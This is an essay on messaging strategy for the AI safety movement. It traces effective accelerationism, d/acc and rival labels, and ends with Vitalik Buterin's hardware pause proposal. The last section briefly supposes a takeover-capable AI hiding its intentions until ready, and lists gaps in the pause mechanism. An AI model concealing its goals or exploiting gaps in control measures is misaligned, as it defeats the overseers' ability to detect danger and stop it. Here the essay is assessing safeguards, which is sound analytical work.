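# Positive visions or "stop": how the AI safety movement should speak to the public

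## What the dispute is about, and the parts of a political message

People who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm disagree about how to talk to the public about it. Some would start by describing a future worth having and present safety as the way to reach it. Others would say outright that companies must stop racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most mental work. The two groups often want much the same laws, but they disagree about which message will get those laws passed and who should deliver it.

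The dispute has been much influenced by effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a rival online movement that started in 2022 and wants to build AI faster. It gave technologists a cheerful label for themselves at a time when people worried about AI mostly offered warnings. Suggested labels for the worried side include "hum/acc", for pro-human acceleration, and "love/acc", for love-centred acceleration.

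In September 2026 the warnings became national news in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and accused Anthropic and a former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on laboratories and countries to cooperate and "pace" the technology. President Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", as Basu reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026).

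### The camps and their contested names

A "safetyist" is someone who wants to slow or constrain AI development because of its dangers. Opponents often use the word as a reproach. An early example is RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023), an essay against what its author saw as overblown, science-fiction reactions to ChatGPT. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber go further in their 2024 book *Boom*. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), they argue that "AI safetyism" has come to dominate Silicon Valley and could itself become an existential risk by holding back progress. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control.

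In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, disputes the picture of safetyists as people who would remove every risk from life no matter what was lost. She says the people she knows in AI safety are early adopters who admire the industrial revolution and like long-odds bets with huge potential rewards. But she concedes that some of the community's favourite policies, such as the 2023 push to license the training of the most advanced models, put stability and central control ahead of open experiment. A more appealing name would not answer that objection, because it concerns the policies safety advocates ask for.

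The term "AI safetyist" is not always pejorative. Häggström (2024), a mathematician, uses it neutrally in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, though he places himself mostly on the safetyists' side.

Accelerationists hold that technological development, including AI, should go faster and face few restraints. According to Häggström, accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen see excessive caution and overregulation as the greatest AI-related threat to human flourishing. Andreessen also argues that people who obstruct AI obstruct life-saving inventions and so share the blame for deaths. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* scorns this claim.

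Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the word "accelerationism", defines it in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) as a cultural movement that embraces technology to reach "a postcapitalist future". Few of today's accelerationists want to leave capitalism behind. Basu applies the word to the Trump administration's AI policy, which the investor David Sacks helped build on the premise that the government should remove regulation and treat China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. The safety side's opponents in 2026 therefore include people with direct access to the president, as well as people with slogans in their online profiles.

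"Doomer" and "decel" are plainer insults. "Decel" is short for "decelerationist" and presumably plays on "incel", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, also lists "safetycel" among the technology world's labels. "Doomer" is the one that stuck, and its meaning is loose. *Some reasons to not say doomer* describes asking people at a party what the word meant and getting definitions that differed from the writer's own, which was a person who puts the chance of disaster above 80% or so.

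The people these words describe have struggled to find a substitute. According to Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, they gave up "AI safety" when others took the phrase over, then lost "AI alignment" the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, then proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism" as a name nobody could co-opt, but few people adopted it. "Doomer" came from their opponents, and Landau-Taylor uses it, with an apology, because readers wouldn't recognise any other name.

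AI ethics researchers form a third camp. They worry mainly about present harms such as biased software, faked video and lost privacy, and many distrust both safetyists and accelerationists. Häggström would like them to ally with the safetyists against the accelerationists, though he notes that in a 2023 public debate an AI ethicist and an accelerationist argued together that the existential risk is not real.

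### Five parts of a message

Choosing between hope and warning involves more than one decision, because a political message has at least five parts, any of which a campaigner can change: the label, the promised future, the named danger, the demand and the messenger.

The label is the name that a cause or policy goes by. Labels help recruit supporters. The design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot, quoted by Santiago Cortés, says that a label like e/acc lets the people who adopt it feel that they are doing good and that they share an enemy. Labels can also lose their meaning. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that everyone now claimed to support "AI safety" but meant something different by it. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), the White House has since made "Super Intelligence" its preferred term for AI in general.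 Campaigners who want to stop superintelligence therefore share their key word with an administration that wants to speed AI up.

The promised future is what the audience gets if the campaign succeeds, and it can be vague or concrete. In 2014 the investor Peter Thiel distinguished "indefinite" optimists, who expect things to improve without knowing how, from "definite" ones, who describe a future and plan for it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* uses this distinction to explain what e/acc was reacting against. The distinction matters here because "a positive vision" might mean a sentence about flourishing or a detailed picture of a working week, and audiences may not respond to both alike. The content of the vision matters too. *Positive visions for AI* credits e/acc with valuing growth, innovation and energy, but faults it for failing to put human well-being at the centre.

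The named danger is the harm that the message warns of. It could be extinction, though Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. It could also be a near-term harm, one that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children. Speakers can give different reasons for caring about the same danger. Many safety advocates used to stress the vast number of future lives that extinction would prevent. Häggström still accepts that argument but has become less keen on using it in public, because it is simpler to say that AI might kill everyone alive, including the listener's family, within years.

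The demand is what the speaker wants someone to do. Demands vary in size and in whom they address. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Amodei's "pace" is a much softer demand. Trump's answer to the September warnings amounts to no demand, since he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

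The messenger is whoever delivers the message. ABC News reports that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI echoed Coxon's call to slow down, some critics suspected them of courting investors before their companies' stock-market listings. That suspicion was harder to raise against Coxon, who had just quit, though the hosts of the technology podcast *All-In* still portrayed the uproar as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Connor Williams extends the worry about motives to the activists. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied many of AI safety's early members, has grown too close to the AI companies, and that humanists should take over the lead.

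*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement for keeping humans in charge of AI, has a much wider range of endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Pause AI, whose name is itself a call to halt, also endorsed it, so an organisation can evidently adopt a pro-human label and still call for a stop.

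### One policy in four wordings

Two messages can share a demand and differ in everything else. The four wordings below all call for a binding law that bars companies from training a more powerful model until safety tests for such models exist. They are illustrations, not quotations from any campaign, and each ends with the same sentence.

A message calling for a halt could read: "Stop the race. AI companies are building machines that they cannot control and that could kill us all. No company should train a more powerful model until safety tests for it exist."

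A message framed as a pro-human vision could read, "Keep the future human. AI can help us cure diseases and give us back our evenings, with people still making the decisions. No company should train a more powerful model until safety tests for it exist."

A message framed as defensive acceleration, the idea of speeding up protective technologies first, might read: "Build the shield before the sword. We could have vaccines within weeks and software that resists attack before AI helps anyone build a new weapon. No company should train a more powerful model until safety tests for it exist."

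The movement could frame its message as protecting jobs and children: "Protect our kids and our paychecks. Chatbots are harming children, and employers are using AI to replace workers. No company should train a more powerful model until safety tests for it exist."

If one spokesperson reads out all four, the messenger and the demand stay fixed and the other three parts move.

| Wording | Label | Promised future | Named danger |
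|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stop the race | None | Extinction through loss of control |
| Pro-human vision | Keep the future human | Cures, free time, human decisions | None stated |
| Defensive acceleration | Build the shield before the sword | Fast vaccines, secure software | People armed with AI-made weapons |
| Jobs and children | Protect our kids and our paychecks | None | Harm to children, lost work |

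The pro-human wording differs from the halt wording in three ways: it has a new label, it adds a positive future and it drops the threat of extinction. If it won in a survey, a campaigner couldn't tell whether people responded to the hope or disliked hearing about extinction. If a message about jobs and children beat the halt wording, the result would help a campaigner choose which danger to name. It wouldn't show whether hope works better than warning, because both messages are warnings. To test that, a researcher could give everyone the halt wording and give a random half of the audience two extra sentences about cures and free evenings.

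Keeping the demand the same across versions is somewhat artificial. Someone who believes in defensive acceleration would more naturally ask for money to build defences, so the training limit fits that version a little awkwardly. The jobs-and-children version has a worse problem, because a limit on future models does nothing about the chatbots that children already use, and an opponent would notice this. A danger that moves people may not support the demand that follows it.

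Framing means choosing which side of a matter to present while the facts or the policy stay the same. In the strictest cases, only the description changes. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 people in 100 survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die of it. The training limit can be reworded in nearly the same way, since "stop until tests exist" and "go ahead once tests exist" describe one rule, but the first sounds like a ban and the second like the approval of a new drug. The four wordings are frames in a looser sense, because they recommend the same policy but make different claims about the world, and a listener could believe one and reject another.

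### What a message can achieve

A message can succeed in four ways, and success in one does not guarantee the next. It can win attention and get people talking. It can change beliefs, for instance about whether AI might escape human control. It can raise support for a policy, which pollsters measure. And it can lead to action, such as a vote, a donation, a call to a legislator or, eventually, a law.

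Coxon's resignation drew attention on a scale that few campaigns manage, but it is harder to find action that followed. On September 29, the White House held a signing ceremony for a voluntary, 308-word safety pact. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law", according to ABC News. A different message might have achieved more with the same month of publicity. That can't be tested after the fact, which is one reason to run experiments.

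Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think important, whichever side they take. It comes between support and action, since a voter may favour strict limits on AI and still choose a candidate based on rent prices. A message that converts nobody can therefore still matter if it moves AI up the list for people who already agree. Rising salience also carries the risk that people will divide over the issue by party. Basu reports a fear inside the AI laboratories that the public will come to hear warnings about catastrophe as anti-Trump politics.

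The same distinctions matter in the dispute with AI ethics. Ethicists complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Häggström cites two early tests of this complaint, which measured different outcomes. Erich Grunewald tracked signs of attention and resources during 2023, after the first wave of extinction warnings, and found that AI ethics had gained over the year, though other events that year might explain the gain. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who were first exposed to AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems ethicists raise. Häggström calls neither test conclusive, but both suggest that warning about one danger need not reduce attention to others (Grunewald) or support for tackling them (Friedrich).

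## Effective accelerationism: how a slogan spread and then faded

Effective accelerationism started as a joke label among a few people talking online late at night. About seventeen months later, Marc Andreessen listed two of its founders among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. By 2026, people who had followed the movement were calling it dead. Safety advocates who suggest "hum/acc" or "love/acc" want to copy its rise, so it matters to them what the label did and whom it helped.

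### The older "/acc" labels

According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, the word "accelerationism" dates from 2008, when Noys used it for the ideas of the English philosopher Nick Land. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* explains Land's belief that capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence. In his view, markets and companies process information and keep replacing human judgement with cheaper machinery, and people are temporary hosts for this process who can't stop it. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future" and has not retracted the claim.

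Land's readers split into camps and marked themselves with prefixes on Twitter. "Left/acc" hoped that technology would take society beyond capitalism to an automated socialism. "Right/acc" sided with the inhuman process. "Unconditional/acc" treated acceleration as something to observe and believed no political programme could steer it. People were already tiring of the prefixes by 2019, when Xenogothic's *How Green Was My Velocity* reported on a proposal for ecological variants. One user complained about the letters that "panicked crypto-leftists" kept putting in front of "/acc" in their profiles. Another, @Outsideness, thought more "dewy-eyed Virtue Accelerationisms" were probably inevitable.

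The founders of e/acc therefore inherited a naming convention, in which a new letter went before "/acc", and a customary place to display the label. They also inherited an association with neo-Nazis, who had adopted "accelerationism" to mean hastening social collapse through terrorism.

### From a joke to a manifesto

An account called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* lists posts from as early as May 31 and June 1, including a newsletter in which a user known as "swarthy" explained that e/acc was neither effective altruism nor right-accelerationism. On July 10, Jezos and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, published the main statement of the doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

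The founders described these months in a voice chat with Andreessen, available in a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They had been talking in rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, and bonded over their dislike of effective altruists and AI safety advocates. Jezos recalled that effective altruism was popular "and we decided to troll them a bit".

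bayeslord also had a more serious worry. In a 2019 paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom had discussed how fragile civilisation might be in the face of new technology, and bayeslord took its recommendation to be worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. Meanwhile people like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruist causes, were gaining political influence. bayeslord feared that those with the money would come to agree with those who wanted the control.

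Effective accelerationism (e/acc) spread slowly at first. A joke about an e/acc flag, posted in June 2022, had just over 200 likes ten months later, by Know Your Meme's count, and posts from October 2022 did about as well. The New Atlantis attributes the later surge to a reaction among technologists. After ChatGPT's release that November, prominent technologists began signing letters that warned about their own work, and others in the field found this strange and disheartening.

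Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16. He never uses the phrase "effective accelerationism", but he endorses accelerationism by name, borrows Land's "techno-capital machine" and puts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord at the top of a long list of recommended thinkers that also includes Land. He promises a fairly specific future, with intelligence and energy almost too cheap to charge for, a thousandfold increase in energy use, a population of 50 billion or more and, eventually, settlements on other planets.

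Much of the manifesto is an attack, however. It opens with "We are being lied to", and a long passage near the end lists its enemies. Andreessen says these are bad ideas, not bad people, and counts "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the names for a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he went too far near the end. Andreessen also insists that techno-optimism is neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) disputed both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

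On December 1, 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on machine learning at a large technology company before leaving to start his own. Verdon confirmed his identity and posted a photograph of himself the next day. Pirate Wires (2023) attacked the reporter for naming him against his wishes. Verdon was the most recognisable figure in the movement, which called itself leaderless. His account had 67,100 followers at the time, Studio Dirt reported.

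### The doctrine in its own texts

The *Notes* begin with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe favours arrangements of matter that take in free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, waste heat and disorder). They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, because living things do this well and more copies of them do more of it. Intelligence, they argue, lets living things find resources faster. They see companies and states as bigger organisms made of people, and because a market sends resources to the ones that prove useful, they conclude that capitalism is itself "a form of intelligence".

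From this they conclude that nobody should try to steer from the top. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. In a toy market, two companies start at equal size, and one stands still while the other grows by 20% a year. Their combined growth is 10% in the first year and about 10.9% in the second, because the faster company now makes up more of the total. If one company instead shrinks by 20% a year and the other grows by 40%, combined growth again starts at 10% but reaches about 18.2% in the second year. Average growth rises faster when companies differ more, so a regulator who makes every company behave alike slows the improvement.

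According to the *Notes*, markets and technology are together heading towards an end point, the "technocapital singularity", and helping it along means following the "will of the universe". The *Notes* add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Jezos expects that consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars.

In the conversation with Andreessen, Jezos also gave markets the role that others give to alignment research. He described companies as local control loops. Each finds a problem, earns money by fixing it and adjusts when it gets things wrong, and he argued that no central planner could correct errors as quickly. bayeslord added that when a few organisations hold systems far stronger than anything available to everyone else, a criminal has much to gain by building or stealing one. If capable models spread widely,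 the rest of society adapts and the advantage shrinks. bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", after "alpha", the investors' term for an edge over the market. The argument depends on defences improving about as fast as attacks, and bayeslord gave no evidence on that.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a philosophy with no allegiance to biological life has given up on human beings. Palladium's essay argues forcefully that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, would be deadly if it is possible at all, and that most people who call themselves e/acc avoid the question. Drawing on informal conversations, the essay describes two kinds of accelerationist. The naive optimists said that technology had always been good for people, and seemed uninterested in whether this would hold for AI. The honest extinctionists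 agreed that machines would replace humanity and thought we might as well get on with it.

The founders reject the charge of indifference. bayeslord said that e/acc supports work on alignment, which bayeslord prefers to call "reliability engineering". He said the movement only wants "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The *Notes* argue that people need not fear a future of unconscious "zombie" superintelligences, because conscious minds would outcompete them, and compare the wish to keep intelligence in human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Andreessen instead says the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

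The reply about consciousness doesn't answer the objection. The *Notes* assert that unconscious minds would be at a disadvantage but don't show why. Even if that is true, a galaxy of conscious machines with no people in it would satisfy the doctrine. Andreessen's reply does address human welfare, but it relies on the record of earlier technologies, none of which could do most of the thinking that people do.

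A second objection is that what nature does doesn't establish what people ought to do. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil, and who explains nitrogen cycles to her instead. Even if the doctor's science is accurate, it gives her no reason to accept dying.

According to one critic, some accelerationists answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This replaces a moral claim with a forecast, and if the forecast is right, it is hard to see why anyone needs a movement to bring the result about. The physics also applies equally to start-ups, regulators and effective altruists, and the *Notes* never explain why a moratorium would be less a product of thermodynamics than a product launch is. The theorem about variance has a similar gap, because "fitness" in the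 toy market means only growth, so a company that grows by addicting its customers counts as an improvement.

Palladium's essay also uses the logic of competition against the people who preach it. It argues that life works by dividing into small units that look after their own interests, so someone who works to advance intelligence in general will lose to someone with a plan of their own.

Supporters of progress had a milder complaint. The essay *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, from The Roots of Progress, praises the boldness of e/acc but finds little in it beyond "memes and vibes". Many safety advocates could agree with its argument that safety is a part of progress, achieved by engineers and institutions, and that a public with deep fears about technology will never accept a cavalier approach.

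### What most adopters meant

These objections apply to the founders' philosophy, which most people who used the label seem never to have adopted. When Andreessen joined the founders' voice chat, he wasn't sure whether he counted as a full member. He said the world had suffered from fifty years of stagnation, that slow growth made politics bitter, and that we should "slam the throttle forward". When he asked whether that was e/acc, Jezos said he had "nailed it", though Andreessen hadn't mentioned entropy or the will of the universe.

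Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* gives another adopter's reasons. The writer looked for reasons not to take the name and found none. E/acc recalled the enthusiasms of 1990s futurist mailing lists, such as mind uploading and space settlement, along with a libertarianism more radical than the writer's own in practice. The writer also found the *Notes* the most interesting of the founding texts. Other adopters liked technology and disliked regulation. A critic writing in December 2023 guessed from surveys that perhaps 15% of people displaying the label accepted a future in which machines replace humanity. This rough figure fits Palladium's impression that many adopters used AGI as a political symbol without taking it very seriously.

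An informal Twitter poll described in The New Atlantis found that self-identified accelerationists were split about evenly between left and right. Some of them probably agreed on little except whom they opposed.

### Why the label travelled

The name "e/acc" is five characters long and fits after a person's own name, so everything that person posts advertises the movement. People could join by editing their profiles, without having to donate, change jobs or read anything. Besides Andreessen, the prominent technologists it attracted included Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some of these supporters put "e/acc" in their display names or profiles.

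Effective accelerationism also had an established opponent in effective altruism, which its name mocks and which was then in serious trouble. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a year later people with effective altruist concerns were blamed for a fight over control of OpenAI. The Roots of Progress disliked e/acc's style but understood the backlash, and called the constant focus on doom exhausting.

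The vagueness was also useful. bayeslord said the founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals to their critics, so they published only a few principles. bayeslord thought that leaving so much unsaid had reduced the "attack surface" for critics. Most organisers would hesitate to recommend vagueness, but it let people with very different views interpret the principles as they wished.

Jezos gave the explanation closest to the case for positive visions. He called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity" and said he had built it for talented friends who had read too much about AI doom and become depressed about the future. He thought engineers at large companies had learned to feel guilty about their work. "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," he remembered thinking. That message suited engineers very well, but it offers less to people in other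 jobs, such as nurses and lorry drivers.

### Rival accounts of the decline

The 2026 accounts of e/acc's end are mostly recollections by people who had called themselves e/acc or argued with those who did. One former observer says it peaked in the summer of 2024. Another remembers large meetups in London that no longer take place, though smaller ones continue under other names.

Accounts differ on why e/acc faded. According to one, it faded because it had won. Its supporters wanted the government to leave the technology industry alone, and once the Trump administration had largely adopted that view, they no longer needed the label. Noys had imagined a supporter of the older accelerationism making a similar argument, that the movement had put technology at the centre of debate and could now end with honour.

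A second explanation is that AI became ordinary. Believing in AI set a person apart in 2023, but no longer did once everyone had the tools at work. By then, people also associated the technology with anxious graduates and a flood of mediocre products.

The third explanation is that members had nothing to do except post, and otherwise lived much like anyone else in the technology industry. A sympathetic article in The New Atlantis, published before the decline, gives this some support. It found no agenda in e/acc and called it a "cultural mirror".

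Some people who still hold these views deny that the movement died, because plenty of accelerationists never used the name or no longer bother with it. Verdon still argues for e/acc in public, and has debated Vitalik Buterin, who wants to speed up defensive technologies first. Okolo (2025) wrote in *Science* that AI accelerationism had gained traction in Silicon Valley over the previous three years, with e/acc as its most prominent form. That paper, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, appeared more than a year after e/acc's supposed peak. The idea may have kept spreading while the name went out of fashion, so Okolo and those who say e/acc died could both be right.

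None of these explanations is backed by a count of how many people used the slogan. The firmest numbers are a few hundred likes in 2022 and the 67,100 followers in December 2023, and neither covers 2025. Follower totals are a poor guide because people rarely unfollow an account when they lose interest. A monthly count of profiles displaying "e/acc" would be much better. If that count began falling well before the presidential election of November 2024, victory can't have started the decline. Boredom with AI wouldn't explain the decline if people replaced the tag with a newer one. Search data would help less, because events such as the Forbes story prompt curious outsiders to look up the term.

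Effective altruism, e/acc's chosen enemy, was still a public target after the name e/acc had faded. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on September 16, 2026, an account linked to the US Department of War posted that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The post is consistent with the theory that e/acc won, but it could equally have come from officials who had never heard of e/acc and had their own disputes with effective altruists. The slogan, a change of government and a great deal of industry money all pushed in the same direction, and nobody has separated their effects.

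### Who was persuaded

Nearly all the known adopters were technologists. According to bayeslord, most of them did not need persuading, because the beliefs "were already there in a lot of people". Giving those beliefs a name was still an achievement by the founders, since it helped people who had thought they were alone find one another, and a few rich and well-connected people joined in.

No friend or critic of effective accelerationism (e/acc) cites a survey showing that it persuaded the public. The limited evidence from outside the circle suggests the opposite. In March 2023, the musician Grimes told the founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving people at non-profits to agitate for regulation. That is one person's impression, but she was in a position to hear such things.

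It is unclear how much optimism helped e/acc spread, because the movement offered recruits a bright future, a flattering role, an enemy and a short name all at once. Any of these might have been the main attraction. Its demand was also easy to meet, since it asked builders to keep building. A safety campaign that borrows the "/acc" suffix would have to get its members to press for a law.

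## d/acc, hum/acc and love/acc: cautious versions of the slogan

Some people have kept the "/acc" suffix but changed what gets accelerated. The most developed version is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants to build protective technologies first, without handing control of them to a small group. Within fourteen months he had added a plan for switching off most of the world's AI hardware in an emergency.

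### Buterin's case in 2023

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, accepts most of Andreessen's case about the past. He points to a chart of life expectancy on which the world wars are visible but small beside a century of gains, and concludes that delaying technology by even ten years would do great harm. He makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He thinks it has more in common with the origin of life, or with humans surpassing monkeys, than with inventions that changed societies, such as the telephone and the printing press. He also accepts that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors.

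He also fears that people will respond to this danger by concentrating power. In November 2023 he asked people in nine online polls whether they would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. The polls covered three platforms and three possible monopolists. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them.

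The polls were small, the respondents were self-selected, and the question compared only two kinds of restriction. Based on these polls, Buterin still suggested in the essay that launched his cautious acceleration slogan that an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than the licensing schemes then under discussion.

### Two tests for a technology

Buterin sorts technologies by whether they favour defence over attack and whether they spread power or concentrate it. He thinks the two are connected, because free societies do best where attack is difficult. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping to preserve a system in which cantons do much of the governing and referendums settle major questions. He describes the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case.

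A technology can pass one test and fail the other. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) cites a thought experiment from the Bostrom paper that alarmed e/acc's founders, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. The tag might stop a terrorist from making a virus, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran the system. Free software for breaking into power stations would fail the other test, because everyone could have it but it would make everyone less safe.

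Some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Buterin counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, and says that unclear cases don't discredit the principle any more than they discredit "freedom". That is reasonable for bombs and vaccines but less reassuring for general-purpose AI, because the same model can find a software flaw for the owner to fix or for a thief to exploit.

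The first test, d/acc, in effect gave an existing safety idea a name that e/acc supporters already liked. Effective altruists had been calling the idea "differential technology development", and Buterin tells them that d/acc is a re-branding of it with more weight on liberal and democratic values. He tells e/acc supporters that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc.

The early reception was friendly. Fortune (2023) covered the 10,000-word essay in the week it appeared, and Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, called it thoughtful and admired how it combined ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin thanked, among others, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Sriram Krishnan, then an investor at Andreessen's firm, for feedback. The label's contribution is hard to judge because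 Buterin was already famous among technologists and had written a long, conciliatory argument to go with it.

### What d/acc would build

The biological part of the programme is the most detailed. It includes ultraviolet light to disinfect air, better filters, monitoring of waste water for germs, and vaccines that local manufacturers could make from open recipes. Buterin wants people worldwide to have access to a vaccine they could take as a nasal spray less than a month after an outbreak starts.

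In his 2025 essay he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers beep when they detect the virus in the air, and 60% of people respond by wearing masks and staying at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that average would be three in today's buildings and cleaner air halves it to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut the spread they cause by two-thirds, the average drops by another 40%, to 0.9, and the disease dies out without a lockdown.

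In cybersecurity, Buterin favours phones with a separate secure chip, browsers that isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove one fact without revealing others. Someone could use such a proof to show a website that they are a unique citizen of a particular country without revealing which citizen they are. The site could then keep out fake accounts without collecting names.

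He treats public information separately because people often disagree about who the attacker is. His main example is Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, formerly Twitter. Its algorithm ranks notes that users across the political spectrum approve of above notes that are merely popular. He also recommends prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices show how likely bettors think those events are. He admits that calling all of this "defence" involves some shoehorning.

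Buterin also says that these technologies don't solve the problem of superintelligence. His long-term answer in 2023 was for people to merge with AI gradually. The merger would begin with tools such as image editors in which an artist and a machine take turns, continue with devices that connect brains to computers, and might end with human minds running on machines. He concedes that the later stages "get weird". Many people who like the idea of faster vaccines would probably dislike the idea of merging with AI.

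His argument for d/acc as a message is mostly about developers. He thought safety advocates were telling them "you should just stop", while e/acc told them they were already heroes. Under d/acc, they would have profitable things to build but would have to choose them more carefully. He guessed, without offering a test, that such a message "may be a winner" and that it might be easier to accept than a call to pause AI with no alternative.

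### When there may be no second try

Much of Buterin's optimism comes from cases where one generation of technology caused a problem and a later one fixed it. London's smog cleared, and the ozone layer is recovering. He stresses that these fixes were not automatic. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and decades of concern about the climate led companies and states to pay for better solar panels.

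Safety-minded readers replied that people had lived with all these problems for years before solving them. Londoners breathed badly polluted air for generations and survived to clean it up. If the first superintelligence can kill or permanently overpower everyone, nobody will be able to build a corrected version. Defences would have to work the first time, against an attacker more capable than any people have faced.

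A shortage of time makes this worse. Buterin said the criticism he found most compelling came from people who expected AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that the world could install air filters and rewrite its software if it had fifty years to prepare, but that with only six it would also have to slow the dangerous work, through laws that might anger powerful people. Buterin wrote his 2025 essay largely in response to this argument.

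### A stop button inside an acceleration slogan

The first part of his answer is legal liability, which would let victims sue over the damage that AI causes. He would start with users, who decide what an AI does and, if liable, would demand tools that stay under their control. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build models or offer them as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make people liable when an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give laboratories and data centres a financial reason to secure their machines.

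One weakness of liability is that no court can award damages after human extinction. Buterin raises another, that lawsuits rarely reach the military, which he thinks is the most likely source of an AI disaster.

If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would add a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In the more advanced version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Each signature would apply to every device, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running.

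All three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could stop the machines by refusing. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is why the target is below 100%. If computing power were cut evenly, a training run that now takes three months would take two and a half years after a 90% cut and 25 years after a 99% cut.

An acceleration slogan therefore includes a severe stopping mechanism. Buterin's button would go further than the open letter of March 2023, cutting computing power by at least 90% for a year or more, including the machines that run ordinary chatbots. The main difference is timing, since the letter asked laboratories to stop at once, while Buterin would build the button now and press it only in an emergency. He held the same view in December 2025, when he wrote on X that a slowdown was good but a pause button for a more critical moment would be more useful.

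The button only partly answers the objection about second tries. Someone has to notice the danger, and a system capable of taking over might hide its intentions until it was ready. Even if one of the bodies refused to sign, the hardware could run for up to a week on its last signatures. Chips made before the scheme began wouldn't have the mechanism. The button could be very valuable against a danger that grew visibly over months. Buterin argues that cutting computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred could decide whether people win a fast contest with a runaway AI.

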